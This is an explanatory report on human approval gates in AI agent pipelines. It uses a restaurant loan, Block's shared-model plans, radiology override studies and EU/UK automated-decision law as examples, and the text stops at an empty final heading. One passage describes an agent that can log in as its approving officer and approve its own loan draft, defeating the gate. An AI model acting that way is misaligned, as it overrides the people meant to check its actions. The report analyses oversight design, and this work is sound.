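# Human approval gates in AI decision pipelines: which decisions need a person, and how a shared model changes what the approver sees

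## What an approval gate is and what a shared model adds

An approval gate is a point in an automated process where work stops until a person with authority accepts, refuses or changes a proposed action. Banks put gates before large payments, and software teams put them before new code reaches customers. The process around the gate is a decision pipeline, a chain of automated steps that turns incoming data into a proposed action and then carries it out. Increasingly, the proposal comes from an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software by itself. The agent is then the proposer, and the person who decides on its proposal is the approver.

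In this report's running example, a restaurant takes card payments through a company that also lends to merchants. The company's pipeline detects that the restaurant's cash flow is tightening ahead of a slow season, and an agent proposes a short-term loan of $20,000, which the restaurant would repay from its card sales over six months. A credit officer must approve the loan before any money moves. The example is adapted from Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha's essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026), about Block, the payments company Dorsey runs. The essay's version has no credit officer and no loan amount. All numbers in the example, here and later, are illustrative.

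### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a trigger, the condition that stops the pipeline. The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as one that holds loans above $10,000 for an officer and sends out smaller ones after an automated check (a separate program or model that allows or blocks an action without human input). Other triggers depend on the case, for instance on the proposer's confidence. The choice of trigger matters because the officer never sees a loan that doesn't set it off.

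Once the pipeline has stopped, it sends the officer an approval request with the proposed action, the reasons, the evidence and the available answers. For the restaurant, that might mean the sum and repayment terms, a few lines about the seasonal dip, two years of sales figures and buttons for answering. In *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide to building a gate for responding to computer incidents, the software company Elastic writes that "An approve button with no evidence behind it is not a control." Elastic also wants the reviewer to be able to decide in seconds, which may be enough time to confirm that a server has crashed but is hardly enough to read a restaurant's accounts.

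The officer can approve or reject the proposal. Letting the officer also change it, say to $12,000, is more useful but harder to build, because the pipeline must carry out a version it had not prepared and rerun any automated checks that the first version passed. Asking the officer for information is different from asking for approval. Google Cloud's documentation for its Workflow Builder describes one type of step that pauses the work to ask the user for information and another that pauses it to present results for sign-off. For example, an officer who tells the agent that the restaurant will close for repairs in March has provided information but has not yet approved a loan.

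The answer counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. A junior officer might have a limit of $15,000, and a common rule in finance forbids people to approve payments they requested themselves. Agents can make these limits harder to enforce. An agent with access to a company's email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026). If the agent that drafts the loan can also log in as the officer, it can approve its own draft, and the gate is no longer a check. One remedy is to give each agent its own identity. Block's *Buzz!* describes how the company's open-source workspace for people and agents does this: every agent has its own cryptographic key, the agent's owner signs a narrow authorisation, and the agent then signs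 its work as itself. Anyone can later tell the agent's signature from the officer's.

If the approver doesn't answer, the pipeline can let the proposal lapse, pass it to a second officer, keep waiting, or go ahead. For a loan, letting the proposal lapse looks like the cautious choice, though the restaurant may then miss its payroll. Going ahead would mean lending $20,000 without a person's approval. But acting may be more cautious when the proposal is to cut a hacked computer off from the network, because an hour's delay gives the intruder another hour of access. A designer might reasonably let that action go through at the deadline. Whoever builds the gate has to choose a default for each kind of action, because a pipeline without a stated default will keep waiting.

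The last part is the record. Elastic asks for five things in one place: the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, the deadline that person had, and what actually ran. The last is easy to forget, but it can differ from what was approved if a payment fails halfway or a retry sends it twice. In *Buzz*, the public code repository for the workspace, Block describes a log in which every message, workflow step and review approval is a signed event, so a search finds the approval next to the conversation that led to it. The signature shows whose key approved the loan, but not whether the key's owner read the request.

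### Approval, monitoring and review afterwards

An approval gate is one of several ways to involve a person in an automated decision. Engineers and lawyers often classify these arrangements using three phrases that became familiar through the debate about autonomous weapons. A person is "in the loop" when the system can't act until that person agrees, which is what a gate enforces. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. People are "out of the loop" when nobody is in a position to intervene before the action takes effect.

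In the lending example, an officer on the loop would watch loans go out on a screen and cancel any that looked wrong before the money settled. A distracted officer would let a bad loan through under this arrangement, but would hold up a good one at a gate where unanswered requests lapse. A gate that lets unanswered requests proceed at the deadline therefore works like live monitoring.

A person can instead review decisions after they take effect. A lender might let the pipeline make all its small loans unaided and have an officer read fifty of them each month. The officer can't stop any of those loans, but can find a pattern, such as restaurants that keep borrowing to repay the previous loan, and change the rule behind it. Review suits actions that the company can undo, or that are small enough to lose money on now and then. Many pipelines combine all of these arrangements at different steps,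 so the terms describe individual steps better than whole systems.

### The shared model

To judge the restaurant's loan, a credit officer would traditionally have called a colleague who knew the account. Dorsey and Botha want a computer system to hold what that colleague knows. They published their essay on 31 March 2026 (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*). Most of the essay is about management, and it treats hierarchy as a way of moving information. One leader can manage three to eight people, so a large organisation needs many layers, and each layer slows the information down. They argue that an AI system can now keep an up-to-date model of the whole business and relay information instead.

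Dorsey and Botha call this a world model and divide it into a company model and a customer model. The company model comes from work records. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code, designs and plans already exist in a form that software can read. An AI system can use these records to track what teams are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. The customer model comes from transactions. Block has buyers on Cash App, its consumer finance app, and merchants on Square, its service for sellers, so it often has data on both sides of a sale, which it uses to build a picture of each customer and merchant. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world" because people lie in surveys but a payment is a fact. That is a fair point, but a payment records only one transaction, and a restaurant's cash sales may not appear in the data.

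Software called the intelligence layer sits above the two models and combines Block's basic services into an offer for one customer at one moment. In the first example, the layer takes a short-term loan from the lending service, uses the payments service to fit the repayments to the restaurant, and offers the loan to the owner before the owner looks for money.

"Shared model" is a plainer name for what they describe, a continuously updated record of an organisation and its customers that both agents and staff consult. At an approval gate, the agent that proposes the $20,000 and the officer who approves it now use the same record. The officer can learn far more from it than from a phone call, but it can also mislead both of them in the same way.

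In this scheme, people work "on the edge", where the system meets the outside world. They notice things the model can't detect, such as whether two parties trust each other. They also make the decisions that Dorsey and Botha think a model shouldn't make alone, which are those that involve ethics, novel situations, or mistakes that could be fatal to the company. A modest loan to a restaurant with years of sales history arguably involves none of these, which may be why the original story has no credit officer.

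In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast episode recorded after the essay came out, the host Brian Halligan suggested that the AI makes most of the decisions in a company like this. Botha and Dorsey both disagreed, and Dorsey said it was "facilitating a more context-rich decision". A context-rich decision by a person is close to what an approval gate is supposed to produce.

In machine learning, "world model" also means a neural network trained to predict what an environment will do next, given an action, so that an agent can plan or practise in simulation. Block's model is currently closer to a well-kept record. The officer can see in it that the restaurant's sales fell last winter, whereas a simulator would estimate what happens to the restaurant with and without the loan. Dorsey and Botha want their model to make such predictions, and write that the customer model will grow from raw transaction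 data towards "full causal and predictive models". On the podcast, Dorsey called the predictive part "very much a research bet", though he expects it to pay off.

The shared model resembles older tools. Military headquarters use a common operating picture, a single display of where forces are and what they are doing, so that separate commands can plan from the same information. Manufacturers build digital twins, which are virtual copies of a jet engine or production line, updated with sensor readings.

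### What Block has done since

The essay is Block's plan for itself. One of its two authors, Botha, is a partner at Sequoia Capital, which invested in Block years ago, and he is also Block's lead independent director, as Payments Dive noted. The essay appeared within weeks after Block decided to cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its workforce. Dorsey said AI tools made a smaller company workable, but Payments Dive reported that some observers saw the cuts as an ordinary correction after too much hiring during the pandemic. Dorsey and Botha expect that parts of the plan "will likely break before they work". On the podcast, Dorsey said that Block had made mistakes in choosing whom to cut, and that up to five people still stood between him and any employee. He wanted to reduce that to two or three by the end of the year.

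The clearest approval gate at Block is the one for changes to its production code (the code that runs its live products). Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which includes a letter to shareholders of 7 May 2026, describes Builderbot, an internal agent that was making 15% of these changes by early April. People were involved only in the final decision to release a change, although Builderbot was executing more than 200,000 operations a day. In the first half of April, Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed over 90% of requests to change production code. By June, agents "helped write and review nearly all" of the changes, according to Dorsey, as quoted by Pulse 2.0.

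Incidents following a code change fell by more than 70% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which makes a collapse in code quality unlikely. Block attributes the drop to both AI and a wider push on reliability, so it doesn't show how much the person approving changes at the last step contributes. Better evidence would be the share of changes that approvers reject and how many of those rejections were right.

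Block released Buzz, the workspace with separate keys for agents, on 21 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). People and agents share its channels and their history, so it is the closest public example of the company model in the essay. Its approval gates lagged behind the rest of the product, and in late August the project's *Buzz* page still listed gates for automated workflows as unfinished, with the remark "infra exists, glue still drying". The same page has a story in which an agent drafts the notes for a software release, posts them for review, gets a thumbs-up from a person and ships the release. This example has all the parts of an approval gate (a trigger, a request, an answer and a signed record), and it shows that the answer can be as little as a thumbs-up.

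Block's Square business launched an agent for merchants called Managerbot and later developed it into Squaremates, which became generally available to American sellers on 12 November 2026. Square says the founding idea was that the agent monitors the business and proposes actions, while the seller decides. In a restocking feature now in testing, the agent checks what is running low and fills in an order on the supplier's website, and the seller completes it. The approver here is the customer, whereas in the lending example it is an employee. A real restaurant loan would need both approvals, because the owner must agree to borrow and a person or system at the lender must agree to lend.

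Other companies may soon copy the arrangement. In August Dorsey told investors that Block developed products faster with nearly half its staff gone and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In November Block began offering its internal agent tools to other firms under the name Builderlab (Faye, 2026, *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*).

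Block's profits have also risen, but this is weak evidence for the shared model. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit rose 22% and adjusted operating income rose 92%. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to consumer lending through Cash App. A company can lend more because it understands its customers better, or simply because it has decided to. Loan losses were rising too, and bad lending decisions would eventually add to them, whether a person or an AI had approved the loans.

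## Which decisions depend on a person's judgment

An approval gate delays the restaurant's money and takes up a credit officer's time, so the lender needs a reason to have one. Dorsey and Botha's list of what should stay with people mixes several reasons. Better AI would affect each reason differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

A decision may need a person for any of three reasons: the person has information the system lacks, the case is unlike those the system's developers built it for or tested it on, or the options trade one value against another, so no answer is correct. For each reason, the test is whether the person would still be needed if the model were more capable (reasoned better from the same data) or better informed (had more data).

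High stakes, which Dorsey and Botha also list, aren't a separate reason to require a person's judgment. A large possible loss justifies paying for a second review of a loan, but it doesn't show that a person should do the review.

### Facts the system lacks

Suppose the lender earns $2,000 in fees if the restaurant repays its $20,000 loan, and loses $10,000 on average if the restaurant defaults. The loan breaks even when the chance of default is one in six. The agent works from sales records and puts the chance at 5%, which gives an expected profit of $1,400. But the officer had lunch at the restaurant last week and learned that the owner, who does most of the cooking, is ill and will be away for two months. The officer puts the chance of default at 25%, which gives an expected loss of $1,000.

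A more capable model with the same sales records would still arrive at about 5%, because nothing in them points to an illness. A model given that fact could get the answer right, and the officer could add it by typing one line. The decision therefore needs the officer only as long as the illness stays out of the record. That may be a long time, because the owner may have spoken in confidence, and the lender may not want its customers' medical details in a database that every agent can read.

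Many private facts make no difference to the decision. If the illness raised the chance of default only to 15%, the loan would still earn $200 on average and the officer should approve it. The officer may also misjudge how the illness will affect the business, since a good deputy might run the kitchen well. Extra knowledge helps only if it is true, it is relevant to the decision, and the person weighs it roughly correctly, which experts often fail to do.

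### Cases unlike earlier ones

Now suppose the restaurant has become a supper club that sells a year of dinners in advance every January. Its card sales are very high that month and low for the rest of the year. A scoring model trained on ordinary restaurants may treat the January sales as a boom and propose a large loan in February. An officer who thinks about it briefly will see that the club has already spent or promised much of that money, and that it can't repay a loan from card sales when it will have hardly any until next January.

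A more capable model might remove the need for a person in unfamiliar cases, even without new data. A scoring model has only the patterns in past loans, but a language model that has learned how prepaid subscriptions work can reason about a supper club much as a loan officer who has never seen one would. Unfamiliar cases are harder for everyone, so they need a person only if people handle them better than the model does. That assumption was fairly safe for scoring models, but it is much weaker for language models.

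The remaining reason for a gate is that nobody at the lender knows how often the agent goes wrong on loans to supper clubs. That is a good reason to have a person review those loans for a while and see how they turn out, but it no longer applies after a few hundred of them.

### Choices between values

Without the illness or the supper club, the agent could offer the original restaurant two versions of the loan. The faster version takes a large share of each day's card sales, has an expected profit of $1,400 and leaves a 10% chance that the restaurant will miss a payroll. The slower version takes a smaller share for longer, has an expected profit of $1,100 and cuts that chance to 4%. By choosing the slower version, the lender gives up $300 in expected profit to lower the risk by six percentage points, or $50 a point.

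Sales data can't settle whether $50 is worth paying. A better model might correct the price to $30, but someone would still have to decide whether the cooks' wages are worth that much of the lender's margin. So this reason passes the test, but it doesn't necessarily justify a gate on every loan. The lender's managers could decide once to pay up to $60 a point, and the pipeline could apply that rule to ten thousand restaurants.

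The credit officer is not obviously the right person to choose, since the managers are responsible for the margin and the restaurant's owner bears the risk. It might be better to show the owner both versions.

### When radiologists overrule an AI

In the best-known recent evidence that experts add something to an AI's output, radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were correct. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites these figures to argue that banks need managers who can overrule a lending model.

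The scans come from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, whose researchers published the study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes the design as Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, one of the researchers, presented it at a conference in December 2024. From September 2021 to February 2023, software from Aidoc processed 32,501 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists had the software's result when they read each scan, and they had to enter "yes" or "no" for a clot in their report. The researchers compared these entries with the software's results, and expert radiologists decided which was right when the two differed.

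In *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026), the radiologist and the software agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Experts backed the radiologist in 88.7% of the disagreements. The rate was 85.6% when only the software had found a clot and 89.8% when only the radiologist had. The overall rate presented earlier at a conference was 77%, so this rate seems to depend a good deal on how the experts classify the disputed scans.

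Even the lower figure represents many patients. In the conference data, 3,137 scans showed a clot, and only the radiologist found it in 12.5% of them, or nearly 400. Only the software found it in another 3%. A hospital that relied on the software alone would have sent several hundred people away with an undetected clot.

But the experts reviewed only the disagreements. The study counts a case as agreement if the radiologist and the software missed the same clot, or if the radiologist dropped a correct answer or avoided a mistake after seeing the software's result. The nine-in-ten figure therefore measures how good the overrides were. It doesn't measure how good the radiologists were overall, and Goldberg-Stein said that this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy.

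The figure also depends on the quality of the tool. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans, and a specialist sided with the original report in all but two of those cases. That is a near-perfect score for the radiologists, but a tool that disagrees with the report 84% of the time is easy to overrule. By contrast, in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, an older study of 3,316 patients with suspected lung clots, the AI missed 23 clots and the attending radiologists missed 60, though most of the 60 were in the smallest vessels.

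The Northwell radiologists may sometimes have known things about the patient that the software didn't, but mostly they just read the same image better. That advantage fails the test because better software would shrink it.

A person can be useful even alongside an equally good model if the two make different mistakes. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* gives an example from three hospitals. The AI alone made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms, and radiologists alone made 29, 17 of them missed clots. Radiologists working with the AI made 7 errors.

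The largest dataset is less favorable to the experts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for lung clots at one health system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots flagged by an AI tool in the first year after its introduction, and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or just begun to defer to it. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been adding information.

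Follow-up scans also raise the possibility that some of the clots radiologists diagnosed against the AI's result were never there. Some of the patients with these diagnoses had another scan within 30 days, and in 54% of those scans the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. However, treatment may have dissolved some of the clots, and patients who come back for a second scan aren't typical.

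### Weighing the AI's view against one's own

A radiologist can know something useful and still combine it badly with what the AI found. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists that tested separately whether such knowledge is useful and how well radiologists combine it with the AI's findings. They call information that the person has and the AI lacks "contextual information". In their experiment, this was the patient's clinical history, which consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For example, a shadow on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and it helps to know whether the patient has had a persistent cough.

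The radiologists judged old cases from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers always showed them the X-ray and varied whether they added the patient's history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that reads only the X-ray. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

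The clinical history cut the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the specialists' opinion by 4%. The AI's predictions brought no average improvement, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them. The predictions made their answers more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

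To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model of how people combine evidence:

*log-odds of the person's answer = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds from the person's own reading)*

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and using their logarithm means separate pieces of evidence can be added. An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same X-ray, and so counted some of the evidence twice. The paper calls this signal dependence neglect.

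The loan shows how the two errors interact. Suppose an officer puts the chance of default at 13%, below the break-even point of one in six, and then sees a risk warning from the agent. Taken alone, the warning would multiply the odds of default by four. But it mostly reflects the seasonal dip in sales, which the officer has already allowed for, and its new evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The correct estimate is about 15%, so the officer should approve the loan. An officer with the radiologists' habits gives the warning about a quarter of its proper weight but counts the dip twice, arrives at about 21%, and refuses a sound loan.

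Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that double counting can make decisions worse than they would be without the AI, but that giving the AI too little weight can't do so by itself. They also find that a hospital whose radiologists have these habits should assign most cases either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who does see it. This is awkward for approval gates, where the approver nearly always sees the AI's proposal.

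That advice would change if radiologists were better at weighing the AI's prediction against their own reading. A perfect combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, and 48% of them did improve with the AI's help.

The clinical history, like the owner's illness, is information a model could use if it were given it. CheXpert lacked it because privacy rules and practical difficulties keep such records out of training data. A system given the doctor's notes along with the X-ray would remove much of the person's advantage.

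### People and AI across hundreds of experiments

Similarly disappointing results appear outside radiology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare very different tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an approver does.

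The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves. If so, an officer who is worse than the agent at judging ordinary loans will also be bad at spotting the loans it has misjudged.

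These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, the experiments predate the most advanced language models and mainly tested classifiers. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

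The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. It is based on only 171 comparisons because few researchers tested the AI by itself. The team also checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so it may have missed some errors. Still, the AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, which involve choosing from a set of options, as an approval does. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the team warns that this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

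*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a more hopeful reading of the older experiments. It re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right. The human–AI combination did somewhat better when participants got feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. The evidence is tentative, but it makes sense that people need to see an adviser's mistakes before they can learn when to ignore it. Credit officers have little chance to learn this way, because they wait months to find out whether a restaurant repays and never find out whether one they refused would have repaid.

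All of these experiments use tasks with answers that researchers can score, so they exclude choices between values. In tasks like the bird photographs, the person and the AI also see the same thing. The results are therefore good evidence that a person with nothing extra to contribute tends to make a stronger model's decisions worse, but poor evidence about a person who knows something the model doesn't, such as an officer who knows that the owner is ill.

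### Expertise in directing an agent

Expertise can shape the work from the start, as well as when an approver judges a finished proposal. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

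A model read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the subject of the task, regardless of job title. An accountant who has never used Python would still count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and caught the case it mishandles at the end of the month. The strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, that users had got what they wanted. Novices' sessions met it 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

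A background in software mattered much less than knowledge of the subject. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. A working knowledge of the subject gave most of the benefit, and mastery added only a little. If lending is similar, a loan officer who understands restaurants reasonably well may be nearly as useful as an expert.

The comparison has weaknesses. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so clear instructions alone could raise a user's score on both. The researchers compared sessions with similar tasks, but they couldn't assign expertise at random. They also didn't measure how the agent would have done with no user to direct it. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells the agent, although a finding that customers need expertise wouldn't obviously help sales.

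Anthropic applies a similar test to its own result. The company writes that if the benefit of expertise began to shrink, that would suggest models were starting to supply the judgment users now bring.

### Is human judgment irreplaceable?

The World Economic Forum article calls a bank manager who answers for a lending model's decisions "the person they cannot lose". A strong argument against this is that AI now matches or beats experts on many questions that have a clear right answer. A 2019 classifier already outperformed most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, and generative AI does better than people on the decision tasks in the 2026 analysis. Whether a restaurant will repay $20,000 within six months also has a clear right answer, which the lender eventually learns. So the claim about the manager can't rest on people being more accurate in general.

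A sceptic could also argue that almost any unrecorded fact can be recorded, and Block plans to record as much as it can. Unfamiliar businesses also become familiar. Even on questions of value, a written rule would treat similar restaurants more consistently than ten officers with different attitudes to risk.

Value choices and unrecorded facts will remain reasons for human approval, but they justify fewer approvals than they seem to. An officer learns unrecorded facts about a restaurant only through contact with it outside the system. An officer who sees only the approval request knows nothing about the restaurant that the agent doesn't. A company that relies on a shared model instead of the people who used to know its customers may therefore keep its approval gates but lose much of their usefulness.

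When an officer does know something, approval may not be the best way to use it. The officer could enter the fact and let software weigh it, which would avoid the radiologists' mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues caution that people might answer strategically under such a system. For example, an officer who already wanted to refuse the loan could exaggerate the illness. Some knowledge is also hard to enter, such as a feeling after an hour with the owner that something is wrong. That feeling might be perceptive or prejudiced, and the officer may not be able to tell which.

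The argument from values is stronger, but it applies mainly to the people who set the rule. A model may learn to predict what the lender's managers would choose, perhaps very accurately, but that wouldn't give it the authority to choose for them. Law and company policy also reserve some decisions for a person, whatever the model can do. At the gate, a person is needed for cases that the rule's makers didn't foresee. Suppose the restaurant missed a payroll last winter and two of its cooks lost their homes. The managers who settled on $60 a point probably weren't thinking of that, and an officer could reasonably choose the slower loan at a higher price. But the officer's choice adds little if he or she has simply come to share the agent's preferences.

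A lender can check which reasons apply to its own gates by asking officers who refuse or change a loan to write down what information they had that the agent lacked, or which consideration they thought the rule left out. If most of them cite sales figures that the agent also had, they are answering a kind of question that the agent probably answers better.

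## Which decisions law or company rules reserve for a person

Some rules reserve a decision for a person even when an agent would make it more accurately, so that the people affected have someone they can question, appeal to and hold responsible.

Suppose the lender refuses the restaurant's loan. The agent can list its reasons, and they may be correct, but the owner may want to explain that two bad months followed a burst pipe. The owner needs to tell this to someone with the authority to reverse the refusal. If the refusal was careless or prejudiced, the owner may also want someone to answer for it, and an agent can't lose its job or pay damages. The argument for reserving such decisions for a person is that anyone with power over another person's livelihood owes that person a justification, and that only people and the institutions they run can owe anything.

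Critics reply that a person's approval doesn't improve a bad decision. Suppose 1,000 restaurants that would repay apply for loans. The agent alone wrongly refuses 50 of them, while officers who review its proposals wrongly refuse 80. Adding the officers means 30 more restaurants are wrongly refused, and most of those owners would presumably prefer a loan to having a person they can complain to.

This objection applies to signatures but not to appeals. The lender could let the agent decide and offer every refused owner a hearing with an officer. If the hearings reversed 20 of the 50 wrong refusals, only 30 sound restaurants would go without a loan. But a hearing may come after a restaurant has missed its payroll, and some owners will be too busy or discouraged to ask for one. Laws differ on whether a person must be involved before a decision takes effect or only when someone challenges it.

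### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

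The article doesn't define what a person must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. European guidance, as summarised in 2019 by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, requires reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and to have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Routinely applying the recommendation is a token gesture and doesn't meet this requirement.

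In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ would have had nobody to question, because SCHUFA could deny deciding anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

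The ruling rested on a factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It also concerned a score that one company sends to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when the agent and the officer work for the same lender. But it suggests that a lender can't rely on an officer's final review if the officer nearly always follows the agent. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the review is token, since officers would also nearly always agree with a very good agent. The lender would need other evidence that its officers assess the cases.

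In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking Article 22. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since ended the practice and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

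In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change is part of a larger package of amendments to EU digital law. Member states settled their negotiating position on the package only in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Earlier that month the camps in the European Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

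### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs the design of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. A developer must build the system so that its overseers can notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A separate article requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

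Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a lender could comply by having officers monitor the agent and step in. This oversight would be token if the officers couldn't understand the agent's output or had no power to override it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticizes such frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do while giving little attention to whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

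These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards aren't ready. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new date for creditworthiness systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### The UK's change of approach

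The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, lets a company make most significant decisions without a person. The company must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets*). Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

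A decision falls outside these rules if there was "meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO published draft guidance on the phrase in March 2026. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should consider the data behind each decision before it takes effect. They also need the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either. Involvement is meaningful when, for example, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness.

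The same Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services. The corresponding rules don't apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody uses that opportunity.

The ICO's consultation closed in May, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Ministers can add regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could still change.

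EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the British rules cover only decisions with no meaningful human involvement. That gives companies a reason to overstate their staff's part in decisions. The ICO found signs of this when it spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software. Many described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. So it is not very reassuring that 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output in a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026).

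### Applying the credit rules to the restaurant

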